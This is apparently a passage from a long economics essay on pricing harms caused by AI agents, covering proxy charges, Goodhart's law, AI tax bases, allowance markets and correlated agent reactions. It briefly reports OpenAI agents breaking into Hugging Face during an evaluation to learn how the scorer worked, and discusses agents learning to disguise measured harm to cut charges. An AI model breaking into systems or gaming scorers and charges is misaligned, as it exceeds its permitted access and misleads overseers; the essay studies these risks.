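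The claim that the price outperforms a Pigouvian tax applies only to a tax that the authority fixes in advance. The adaptive charge on the shared server, which rises with the load, has the same advantage over a fixed charge, and Andrei and Garlappi describe their price as a Pigouvian tax that adjusts automatically. The advantage disappears if the marginal harm is constant. If a further unit of security were always worth 2, the price would always be 2, and an ordinary subsidy would work equally well.

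The authority no longer needs knowledge of the agents, including their costs, their beliefs and how they responded to earlier charges. The transfer is therefore the most convincing answer so far to the Lucas critique, because if agents find a cheaper way to protect themselves, the outcome changes and the price changes with it. The authority must still know how actions affect the outcome and what each level of the outcome is worth, and for a new kind of harm from AI agents it may know neither.

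The proof also assumes a very large number of agents, each too small to affect the average. This may not describe AI agents well, since one firm can run a great many. If a firm controls half the population and raises all its agents' investment by one unit, the average rises by half a unit, so the firm is paid for only half of the increase. If it controlled all the agents, their investment would never differ from the average, and the payment would give the firm no incentive to invest.

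### Rewarding the cheaper seller

Some rules require knowing only the direction of a harm, not its size. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, 2023) studies one such rule for online marketplaces. Sellers' pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high, much as the two firms in the Cournot experiment learned to divide the market. To set a Pigouvian charge on high prices, the platform would need to know each seller's costs and how much buyers lose. Under the rule in the paper, the platform instead shows buyers the sellers that have cut their prices, so it needs to know only the prices.

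Suppose four sellers have costs of $6 per item, charge $10 and split 100 buyers equally, so each earns $100. If the platform shows only the cheapest offer, a seller that drops its price to $9 gets all the buyers and earns $300. The others can cut their own prices in the next round, and fear of this may stop any seller from going first. A stronger rule also gives the seller that cut its price an advantage in later rounds, as long as it keeps the price low, which makes it harder for rivals to punish the cut.

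In theory, such rules can help buyers a great deal even if the sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. Results were more mixed in simulations with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Achieving these gains could require the stronger kind of rule, which considers past behaviour and does not treat all sellers alike. Learning algorithms can therefore make a rule that ignores past data less effective if it leaves them a way to keep prices high.

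A rule of this kind might be more powerful with AI buyers, since those in Magentic Marketplace mostly took the first offer they received, and a platform could decide whose offer comes first. But the platform has to be right that a lower price is better for buyers. If it looks only at prices, a seller can win the top place and get more customers by cutting quality along with the price.

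## What if the charge falls on a proxy for the harm?

A marketplace that lists the cheapest seller first can promote poor quality, because buyers want more than a low price. Any charge on a proxy has the same weakness. An agent pays less when the measured quantity falls, even if the harm doesn't, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to lower the measurement.

If the operator of a shared server charges agents per job, they can merge their jobs to avoid the charge. The operator then records fewer jobs, but the server is as busy as before.

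A proxy charge can also go wrong when nobody games it, because two agents with the same measurement may do very different amounts of harm.

### One price for unequal harms

The crudest proxy charge sets a single price per unit, even though some agents' units do more harm than others'. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out how high that price should be. Suppose agent i does harm hᵢ with each job and gives up sᵢ jobs when the price rises by one unit. At a price of t, the jobs it gives up next are worth t more to its principal than they cost to run, and dropping each of them avoids hᵢ of harm. A slightly higher price is therefore worthwhile as long as the sum of sᵢ(hᵢ − t) is positive, and the best price is

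t = Σ sᵢhᵢ / Σ sᵢ

The best price is an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each agent responds to the price. An agent that ignores the price therefore has no weight, however harmful it is. Suppose four agents have jobs that do harm of 1, 2, 3 and 6. If they all respond equally, the best price is 3. If the most harmful agent responds only a tenth as strongly as the others, the best price falls to about 2.1, and if it responds three times as strongly, the best price rises to 4.

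The rule changes if agents also react to congestion. Diamond found that the price should be lower when the most harmful users tend to care little about price and a lot about crowding. A higher price then drives away the less harmful users, and the more harmful ones move into the space they leave. Struyven (2012) adds in the teaching notes *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* that the best surcharge can be zero or negative. An agent told to finish quickly at any price reacts to crowding but not to price, much like the traffic in Brown and Marden's network that ignored the toll and took the freed links.

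### How much of the gain can a proxy deliver?

An authority can improve on a uniform price if it measures something that varies with the harm. Suppose the same four agents use 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computing per job. The straight line that best fits harm to computing is

charge = 1.6 × computing − 1

which gives charges of 0.6, 2.2, 3.8 and 5.4 per job, reasonably close to the true harms.

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* how to judge such a charge by how well the line fits. The usual statistic is R², the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Here the squared gaps between charge and harm add up to 1.2, and those between the average harm and each agent's harm add up to 14, so R² is 1 − 1.2/14, or 0.91. Under their assumptions, R² is also the share of the ideal policy's gain that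 the best charge on the proxy achieves.

The squares arise because a larger error in the charge affects more jobs and raises the average loss per job. An agent overcharged by e gives up jobs it should have kept. Their net benefits range from just above zero to e, so the average loss per job is e/2. The number of lost jobs also grows in proportion to e, so the total loss is proportional to e². The same holds for an undercharge.

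To use the result, an authority has to know the harms but not how strongly agents respond to a price, which is the part it usually finds hardest to learn. In exchange, Jacobsen and colleagues assume that:

- each unit does a fixed amount of harm, whatever the charge
- the quantity of each activity changes in a straight line with the charge
- overcharged activities are no more responsive than undercharged ones
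- activities that are close substitutes for each other don't have more similar errors in their charges than other pairs do.

Copies of one AI model would probably violate the last assumption, since they are close substitutes and a charge is likely to be too high for all of them or too low for all of them. On its own, this makes R² understate the gain, because little is lost when work moves between two agents with the same error in their charges. But copies also have similar values of the proxy, and Jacobsen and colleagues prove that this makes R² overstate the gain. It is therefore unclear whether R² would be too low or too high for a population of AI agents.

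In their applications to real policies, the source of the mismatch mattered a great deal. US fuel-economy ratings used to come from a noisy laboratory test, yet a policy based on them still achieved more than 95% of the ideal gain. The rules did far worse because they ignored how long cars last, with an R² of 0.29. Two car models with the same rating can cover very different distances before being scrapped, and so emit very different amounts of carbon dioxide. A tax on the energy an AI model uses per answer would have the same gap, because it would ignore how many answers the model gives.

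### When agents change the measure

The R² result assumes that the charge doesn't affect the proxy readings, but agents that pay the charge have an incentive to lower them. Suppose the third and fourth agents find a way to record less computing without doing less harm. The four readings are now 1, 2, 1 and 2, the harms are still 1, 2, 3 and 6, and R² drops from 0.91 to 0.29.

The table shows the loss compared with the ideal charges, assuming that each agent gives up one job for every unit of charge.

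| Policy | Charge per job for the four agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25 |
| Uniform charge | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 7 |
| Charge on computing, honest readings | 0.6, 2.2, 3.8, 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Same formula, gamed readings | 0.6, 2.2, 0.6, 2.2 | 10.2 |
| New formula fitted to gamed readings | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 5 |

The baseline for R² is a uniform charge, not the absence of a charge. The gamed formula is much better than no charge but worse than charging everyone the same. The authority can undo some of the damage by fitting a new line, which gives the R² of 0.29. The second agent, which changed nothing, then pays 4 for harm of 2, as much as the agent that does harm of 6. It now has a stronger reason to game its own reading, so the new formula may not last long either.

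The British economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed stable relations between the money supply and other quantities, and he warned that such relations tend to break down once an authority relies on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. It is a rule of thumb, and how far it applies depends on how easily agents can change the measure. In the example, computing tracked harm well because nobody yet had a reason to disguise their computing.

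### Measured and unmeasured effort

Employers face the same problem when they pay for performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some of them better than others. If the tasks compete for effort, a larger bonus for a task that is easier to measure draws effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test results will drill pupils for the test and may neglect whatever it leaves out. The model can explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses.

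A small calculation shows what this implies for a charge. Suppose an agent can lower its measured use in two ways. It can truly reduce use by a units, at a cost of a²/2, and each unit avoids harm of h. Or it can disguise m units, at a cost of cm²/2, and avoid no harm. A charge of t makes both equally profitable per unit, so the agent reduces use by t and disguises t/c. The net gain to society is

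ht − t²/2 − t²/(2c)

which is highest at

t = h × c/(1 + c)

A fraction c/(1 + c) of the recorded fall is real, so the best charge is the harm multiplied by that fraction. This charge is always below the Pigouvian level.

If h is 1 and disguise costs a quarter as much as real reduction, only a fifth of the recorded fall is real. The best charge is then 0.2, which gives a gain of 0.1, compared with 0.5 if disguise were impossible. A charge of 1, equal to the harm, would leave society 1.5 worse off than no charge, because agents would spend 2 on disguise. As disguise becomes free, the best charge falls to zero, which corresponds to the fixed wage. If an authority's measure falls quickly but the harm hardly changes, the natural reaction would be to raise the charge, but the authority should consider lowering it.

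### One loophole for every copy

The calculation treats the cost of disguise as a cost per agent. For software, most of that cost may come from finding a loophole, and copying it is nearly free. Suppose a firm must spend $5,000 on testing to find a loophole that saves each agent $20 a year. That isn't worthwhile for a firm with one agent, but a firm with 1,000 agents saves $20,000 in the first year. If the firm sells the method, or a rival works it out from the firm's filings, the loophole spreads to every agent that pays on the same base and can use it. If different activities were charged on separate bases, each loophole would be worth less and fewer firms would pay to search for one.

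An agent can learn to lower the charge without reducing the harm, even if nobody intends it to. If a developer subtracts the charge from an agent's reward in training, each update reinforces whatever lowered the charge, whether that was restraint or disguise. The trained taxpayers in *The AI Economist* learned to shift income between years in this way. There still seems to be little public evidence of AI systems finding loopholes in real tax codes or regulations, and the experiments on fines gave language models little opportunity to find any, since the toner buyers could not split an order. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a common evaluation that July seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents may study a charge base for the same reason, since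 it is also a kind of scorer.

A loophole that thousands of agents adopt within days is easier for the authority to notice than one used by a few taxpayers among many honest ones, because recorded use falls abruptly while the harm does not. One amendment can then close the loophole for all the agents.

### Cars that gained weight

Some of the clearest measurements of gaming come from Japanese cars. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car gets heavier. Suppose the target drops at 1,500 kilograms, and a 1,490-kilogram car just misses the stricter target below that weight. Its maker can comply by improving the engine or by adding ten kilograms to qualify for the lower target.

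Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested for this by looking for bunching, which means more cars at particular weights than a smooth spread would produce. According to *Working Papers*, a series from the energy efficiency research group E2e, they used ten years of data that included two rule changes. They found marked bunching at the weights where the targets dropped, and concluded that the regulation had made cars heavier.

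An early draft by Ito and Sallee put 10% of vehicles at these steps. It estimated the harm from weight itself, such as the greater danger a heavy car poses to others in a crash, at $1,500 for each car whose weight changed, or about $700 million a year. These figures are rough, since the estimates of the loss changed between drafts. The carmakers' response therefore weakened the policy's effect on fuel and also added to a harm that the fuel rules did not cover.

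The regulation used weight only to decide which target a car had to meet, presumably because saving fuel is harder in a heavy car. Ito and Sallee recognise that basing targets on a second attribute can have benefits, but every such attribute gives firms one more number to adjust. Stepped targets make this worse, because the ten kilograms that take a car over a step can be worth far more to the firm than the ten before them. A target that fell smoothly with weight would still reward extra weight, but cars would not bunch at particular weights.

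AI taxes could easily contain similar steps. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider taxes that apply only to models above a certain size, which might be defined by the computation used in training or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). They call such thresholds brittle and expect firms to restructure around them. A developer could stop training just short of the limit or split into specialised companies. Another proposal would lower the tax on systems that score well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. Firms might then tune their systems to the published tests without much reducing the underlying risk.

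### What could an AI tax fall on?

Legislators have started with taxes on inputs. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax directly on the electricity that data centres use. They compare three main tax bases.

| Tax base | What it reaches | How to pay less without doing less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the pieces of text that models process, when sold to users | Use of finished models, but hardly any of their training | Develop models in-house or do the work where no meter counts tokens |
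| Purchases of computing from data centres | Training and use on rented machines | Own the data centre |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Everything that runs there | Move to a place with lower taxes |

Tokens look like the weakest of these proxies because they have no standard size. A developer could lower its tax without saving any jobs or electricity. It could redesign its model's vocabulary to write the same page in a quarter fewer tokens, and so pay a quarter less tax, or it could make the model do more computing for each token.

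The gap in the second tax base is easier to close. An authority could also tax a firm's use of its own machines, though it would have to charge per hour or per operation, because there is no purchase price to take a percentage of.

Electricity and water use are the hardest to disguise, because utilities already meter them. But equal quantities do unequal harm. A gallon of water matters more in a dry region, and a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant causes more emissions than one from a dam. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres because it would charge those running on clean power the same rate as the rest. They also expect the tax to drive data centres elsewhere.

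The mismatch can be more serious in some cases than in others. Jacobsen and colleagues found that little was lost by ignoring where in the United States a refrigerator runs, even though carbon emissions per unit of electricity differ by region. An authority could run the same kind of regression on data centres before deciding whether it needs regional rates.

The best base for the charge also depends on which harm the authority wants to reduce. Household electricity bills in parts of Ohio have risen partly because utilities must build for data-centre demand that may never arrive. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A tax on electricity use would miss this harm, which comes from capacity that data centres reserve but don't use.

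All three bases are poor proxies for harm caused by an agent's conduct. An agent that fixes prices with a rival may need fewer tokens, less computing and less power than one that compares a hundred honest offers. If the regression of such harm on tokens had an R² near zero, the best token tax would do little better than a flat fee per agent. For privacy and discrimination, Faivre and Cen think that pricing the harm may be wrong in principle, because it suggests that a firm may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

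Bornstein and Bedi's own proposal is a market in allowances for the computing that firms use to run finished models. A public body would give each firm, free of charge,

allowances = recent operations × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

The operations are single steps of arithmetic, and the adjustment factor can be 1. A firm that needs less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left over to sell.

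They prove that such a market makes firms compute less. In their model, a firm that performs x operations loses 1/xᵏ from poor performance, each operation costs a, and an allowance for one more operation costs b. Without the market, the firm chooses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With the market, it chooses x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the firm cuts its use from 10 operations to about 7.1.

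But the proof holds the firm's allowance fixed, while the formula ties it to the firm's own use. Suppose each operation earns a firm allowances for r operations, and ignore the delay before it receives them. The true cost of an operation is then a + b(1 − r). A firm exactly at the benchmark has r = 1 and uses 10, the same as without any policy. A firm that needs 20% less power per operation has r = 1.25 and uses about 11.5, which is more than without the policy. If the allowance for an operation cost more than four times as much as the operation itself, this firm could profit from running pointless calculations. In practice, this incentive would be weaker because the allowances would arrive later and regulators would tighten the benchmark over time. Basing allowances on a past year that firms can no longer affect would remove the incentive.

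Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, propose taxing output instead. They are concerned with AI-generated content that makes good work harder to find. If D is the volume of such content, each consumer's extra search cost in their model is β ln(1 + ηD), where β is how much consumers mind the noise and η is a scaling factor. The tax per unit of content is the slope of that cost,

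τ = βη / (1 + ηD)

With β = 2 and η = 1, the tax is 1 when D is 1 and 0.5 when D is 3. It falls as volume grows because, in the model, each further item adds less to the search cost than the last. If people instead cope with moderate clutter and give up when it becomes overwhelming, the tax should rise with volume.

Zhang and Zhang's charge falls on AI content, which is closer to the harm than electricity is, because clutter depends on how much content there is. But it still counts a useful translation the same as a page of spam. The obvious way to avoid the charge is to pass off AI content as human work, but creators in the simulation could only adopt AI, learn new skills, carry on or leave. Zhang and Zhang also suggest a secure label for verified human creators. This would help consumers search and might make false claims harder, as long as verified humans didn't publish AI content under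 their own names.

### Repairing a proxy charge

Adding a second measure can recover much of the accuracy lost to gaming. In the example with four agents, suppose spot checks on the quality of their work give damage scores of 1, 0, 1 and 2. The gamed computing figures alone have an R² of 0.29, and these scores alone have an R² of 0.57. Using both raises R² to 0.86, and the best charges become 2, 2, 2 and 6. A formula with two measures can easily fit only four agents well, so a real authority would need to check its formula on agents it had not used to fit it.

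It helps most to choose measures that a developer can't lower with the same change. Packing more computing into each token lowers the token count but not electricity use, so a charge on both removes much of the benefit of doing so. Faivre and Cen suggest pairing a tax on AI services with one on data centres for a related reason, since the second tax would reach firms that respond to the first by developing their own models.

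Audits allow the authority to measure the harm itself, but only in a sample of cases. If it audits a fraction p of agents at random, it can charge each audited agent the difference between its true harm and what it has paid, multiplied by 1/p. The fourth agent paid 2.2 under the gamed formula and did harm of 6. With audits of one agent in ten, it would face a bill of 38 if the auditors picked it. Its expected total is

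2.2 + 0.1 × 38 = 6

which is exactly the harm. Gaming the reading no longer saves it anything on average. An agent that had paid too much would get a refund on the same terms, so the second agent would lose nothing on average from a bad formula.

This works only if agents can pay the large bill and correctly weigh the small chance of getting it. Several of the language models that bought toner did not weigh such chances well, even when someone told them to. The auditors also have to measure something that agents cannot prepare for, because a published test that is the same each time becomes another proxy.

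The authority could also drop the proxy and charge for harm after it has happened, as courts do when they award damages and as the Coasean transfer does with a public outcome such as total emissions. An agent then gains nothing by lowering its token count, but someone has to establish how much harm occurred and, under liability, which agent caused it. Recorded harm can also differ from real harm. If charges depend on complaints, an agent can pay less by choosing victims who are unlikely to complain, so the authority still needs random checks for unreported damage.

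## What if every agent reacts to the signal in the same way?

The charge on the shared server can fail if all the agents react to it at the same moment, even when the authority has solved the measurement problem and the charge always equals the harm.

Under the adaptive charge, the delay and charge on the shared server total the equivalent of 2x hours when a fraction x of the agents use it, compared with 1 hour on a private server. Suppose agents choose a server every round and see only the previous round's load. If 40% used the shared server last round, agents expect a total of 0.8 hours there, so they all pick it. The load rises to 100% and the total to 2 hours, so in the next round they all pick a private server. The shared server is then empty, so they expect a total of zero there and all return. Jobs take an hour whether every agent is on the shared server or none are, so the average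 delay is 1 hour again, as it was without any charge.

The result is very different if only some of the agents, picked at random, reconsider in each round. The average delay from the original example can be written as

1 − x + x² = 0.75 + (x − 1/2)²

so the loss depends on the square of the distance from an even split.

| Share of agents reconsidering each round | Load eventually alternates between | Average delay (hours) |
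|---|---|---|
| All | 0% and 100% | 1.00 |
| Half | 33% and 67% | 0.78 |
| A tenth | 47% and 53% | 0.751 |

Old information makes the swings larger. If a tenth of the agents reconsider each round but the load figure is five rounds old, agents keep moving to the shared server for several rounds after it has filled. The load then swings between about 30% and 70%, and the average delay is about 0.76 hours. Sandholm's proof that tolls lead learning drivers to the efficient pattern assumes traffic adjusts gradually, so it doesn't cover agents that all move at once.

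### How similarity adds up

Agents can also move together only partly, because they share a model or read the same news. Suppose N agents each make a choice with variance σ², and every pair of choices has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

Nσ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 agents each use the shared server with probability one half, σ² is 1/4. If their choices are independent, the variance of the total is 250 and the standard deviation is about 16, so the server usually has between 470 and 530 jobs. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance is 25,225 and the standard deviation is about 159. A correlation this small would be hard to notice between any two agents, but it makes the standard deviation of the total about ten times as large. Relative to its average, the total then varies about as much as it would with only ten independent agents.

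Adding more agents doesn't help. When N is large, the expected delay on the servers is close to

0.75 + ρ/4

whatever the number of agents. It is about 0.775 hours at a correlation of 0.1 and reaches 1 hour at a correlation of 1, which is the case where all agents move as one. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach the same conclusion about AI agents built on one underlying model. The shared model is a risk that remains however large the fleet grows. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, add that correlation may not stay constant. If agents defer to one another more under stress, their actions become more alike just when that does most damage, so a correlation measured in quiet times may be too low. Their numbers are only illustrative.

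### Electrical devices that face one price

Nobody seems to have tested a large population of AI agents under a fluctuating charge, but researchers have simulated the closest existing case, household devices that respond automatically to the price of electricity.

*Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) simulates a million consumers with flexible tasks such as washing. Each consumer has a maximum price and uses one unit of electricity whenever the actual price is at or below it. The consumer's maximum price then drops to a random lower value, because the need is met. In each round when the consumer uses no electricity, its need has a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing, which raises its maximum price. The actual price varies moderately and at random around an average of 1.

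Average demand was 979 units per round, but the peaks were more than 100 times as high, so roughly a tenth of all consumers switched on at once. With one type of price series, the price fell below 0.5 in only 0.14% of rounds, but those rounds accounted for 16% of all demand. The consumers were acting sensibly, since they paid an average price of 0.65. Extreme peaks appeared with every price series that Krause and colleagues tried, including one based on the Dow Jones index.

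In this model, the price synchronizes consumers' demand even though they begin with different acceptable prices. Unmet needs build up across the whole population during an expensive period, and consumers then meet them together at the first low price.

*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect with household batteries. Each household uses 0.5 kilowatts on average, in its own random pattern. A controller charges the battery when the price is below a threshold that rises as the battery empties. With a 40-kilowatt-hour battery, this cut a household's electricity cost by more than three quarters.

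Without batteries, individual fluctuations averaged out and the total load was almost constant. With them, the load was often close to zero or to its maximum. If each battery charges at 2 kilowatts, that maximum is 2.5 kilowatts per household, or five times the average. Without the price response, the load never exceeded twice the average. Peaks also occurred at prices above the lowest, when the price fell after a long expensive period. Generation might still be scarce at that point, so the price response could worsen a shortage that it was meant to relieve.

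Both studies probably exaggerate the danger. Their prices follow a fixed random path and do not rise when demand surges, and Han and colleagues gave every household the same battery and settings. A discovered price avoids the first weakness because it rises when demand exceeds supply.

It did not always prevent swings, though. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated 1,000 thermostat-controlled devices, such as air conditioners, in a market that cleared every five minutes. A device bid more as its room got warmer. The operator announced a base price, and the price rose above that only if demand at the base price would exceed the power line's limit.

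In the main test, the base price was $42 per megawatt-hour for six hours, then $20 for six hours, then $9. At $42, few devices bid enough to run, and within about three hours the rooms had drifted to similar temperatures. At $20, so many devices bid for power that the market price rose above the base price, and demand stayed flat at the limit. At $9, the load began to swing widely and repeatedly hit the limit. Groups of devices with similar bids cooled their rooms, lowered their bids and switched off together, and then the next group switched on.

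Varying the devices' target temperatures made little difference, because a device's bid depends on how far its room is from its own target, and those distances still became similar. Nazir and Hiskens list several other causes, including sudden changes in the base price, long periods without any change, and bidding rules that were too alike.

The auction kept demand within the line's limit, as in the Olympic Peninsula trial, so it prevented the worst outcome in the other two simulations. But it failed to keep the load steady below the limit, where the posted base price applied. An AI agent that postpones jobs while a charge is high would build up a backlog, much like a warm room or an empty battery. An authority should therefore expect a surge when it cuts a charge that has been high for some time, even if the agents run on different models.

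### Risk limits that make banks sell together

The shared signal can also be a rule. Many banks limit their value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a single bad day. Suppose a bank's limit is $10 million. If a bad day means a 5% fall in prices, the bank can hold assets worth $200 million. If markets become more volatile and a bad day now means an 8% fall, it can hold only $125 million and must sell the other $75 million.

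One bank selling that much barely affects the market. But if 100 banks have the same limit and similar assets, they must together sell $7.5 billion when few others are buying. Although each bank's limit is sensible on its own, their combined sales push prices down and cause the losses the limits were meant to guard against. The sales also make the market more volatile. If the bad-day estimate reaches 10%, each bank has to sell another $25 million.

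Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated a market with and without such limits. With them, prices were lower and more volatile, and the troughs were deeper and lasted longer. They think it is a mistake for a bank to estimate risk from past prices as if its own trading, and that of everyone using the same method, had no effect on prices. In *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand add that when banks expect turmoil, their reactions can cause it even if the underlying risks are constant.

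Quiet periods can be misleading for the same reason. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* describes how active trading by financial institutions reduces everyday volatility but makes extreme events larger. These results come from models, so they show a possible mechanism but not how much of any real crisis it explains. The mechanism requires only that the institutions face the same kind of limit, even if they use different software. A fine that begins at a fixed threshold could affect AI agents similarly if a common shock pushed many of them over it together and they all had the same cheapest way back.

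### How alike are language models?

Copies of one model are clearly likely to react in the same way. It is harder to tell how much variety a population gains when its agents run on different models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer would attract independent readers too.

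Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they had nothing obvious in common. In a simulated job market, each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any careful reader would reject, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

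In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remainders were. The remainders were more alike among more capable models. Averaging the remainders across many models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. If choices between the two servers were that correlated, the expected delay would be about 0.87 hours, and nearly half of the charge's benefit would be lost.

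Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider and conclude that buying models from more companies doesn't address the main cause. Their sample of 21 pairs, formed from seven models, is small for that conclusion, and Kim and colleagues found a provider effect in much larger samples. The two studies agree about the effect of capability, which is more worrying because firms tend to replace weaker models with stronger ones.

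*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a measurement from a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the variance formula, that corresponds to an even higher correlation of about 0.68.

None of these figures comes from agents responding to a charge. Similar answers also aren't always bad. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random.

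### When the signal itself is wrong

How much agreement helps depends on how accurate the agents' shared belief is. Suppose agents on the two servers misread the adaptive charge. If their errors are independent and as often too high as too low, the errors cancel out and the split stays even. If all of them overestimate the charge by 0.2 hours' worth, the load settles at 40%. The average delay rises only slightly, to 0.76 hours, but adding more agents would not correct the imbalance.

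Ross and colleagues tested a much more harmful error in their market. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. Under neutral commentary, all three models tested had traded in the right direction every time.

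The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the result may reflect obedience rather than poor judgement. Each setting had only three runs. Each run used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. It does show that a capable agent can do worse than a random one when all the agents read the same false statement.

Agents may also give a public signal too much weight for a rational reason. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider agents that want to match their actions to an unknown fact θ, such as how harmful an activity is. Each agent also wants to be close to what the others do. A principal might reward this, for instance, if a mistake that every firm made is easier to excuse. Agent i chooses an action aᵢ and loses

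(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² + r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here Lᵢ is the agent's average squared distance from the others, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over all agents. The weight r, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about being close to the others. One agent's gain from being closer is another's loss, so social welfare depends only on the agents' distance from θ.

All agents see a public signal y with precision α, and each also has a private signal xᵢ with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. In equilibrium each agent chooses

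aᵢ = (αy + (1 − r)βxᵢ) / (α + (1 − r)β)

An agent that only wanted to find θ would use the same formula with r = 0. The factor 1 − r reduces the weight on private information because the public signal y helps an agent both estimate θ and predict what the others will do. If y is wrong, all the agents are wrong in the same direction.

The average squared error in equilibrium is

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

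and a more precise public signal makes this error larger if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is positive only if r is above 1/2, and its maximum is 1/8, at r = 3/4. Better public information is therefore harmful only if each agent's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. Svensson found that implausible for central banks, which spend far more on studying the economy than any private forecaster.

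The table shows the average squared error at r = 3/4, the case most favourable to Morris and Shin, with private precision set to 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Error in equilibrium | Error with the best use of both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Svensson's factor of eight applies to small improvements in an existing signal. At r = 3/4, introducing a signal where there was none does harm if the signal is less than half as precise as what each agent already knows. Svensson includes this comparison but sets it aside because a central bank can never remove all public information. When an authority publishes its first estimate of some harm from AI agents, however, there may be no other public information, and the firms running the agents may know much more than the authority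 does. Even then, a public signal as precise as each agent's own information is better than none, whatever the value of r.

Morris and Shin, replying with Hui Tong in *Social Value of Public Information*, welcomed the comment for opening a debate about how large the effect is in practice. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, argue that the original conclusion becomes considerably stronger when the authority both informs people about the economy and acts on it directly. An authority that sets a charge and publishes its estimate of the harm does both.

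The model fits some settings much better than others. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) confirms for a wider class of economies that a motive to match others makes agents more sensitive to public information and the total more volatile. Agents choosing a data protocol have this motive, and agents trading in a market may have it too. Agents on the crowded server have the opposite motive, since each would rather avoid the others. They still swing together in the example, but only because none can tell what the others are about to do.

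### Staggered reactions and local prices

The simplest remedy is to spread reactions over time. Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, simulated appliances that postponed their cycles whenever the voltage fell below a threshold. When the voltage dropped, they all postponed at once, and the voltage rose sharply. Then they all switched back on, and it fell further. These swings continued after the original disturbance was over. When appliances acted only with some probability, or after a random wait, the voltage stayed stable, provided the settings were well chosen. A central controller could also assign each appliance a turn.

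Staggering has two drawbacks. Agents respond more slowly to a real emergency. If all of them are on the shared server and a tenth reconsider each round, the load takes seven rounds to fall by about half. Waiting is also against each agent's own interest. An agent on the full server faces a total cost of 2 hours and could halve it by leaving immediately, so principals would want their agents not to wait. The operator may have to enforce the turns by letting each account change servers only in certain rounds.

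The randomness must also be real, because copies of a language model told to "pick a random delay" may well pick the same one. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing a model's randomness settings did not eliminate the similarity among its outputs. Drawing a separate random number for each agent outside the model would avoid this problem.

Local prices divide the population instead of the reaction time. Suppose the 1,000 agents are split evenly across ten servers, each with its own price. If choices have a correlation of 0.1 within a group and none between groups, the standard deviation of the total falls from 159 to 52. But agents that are free to move between servers will all go to the cheapest one, which recreates the problem on a larger scale. Separate prices also don't reduce correlation that comes from a shared model.

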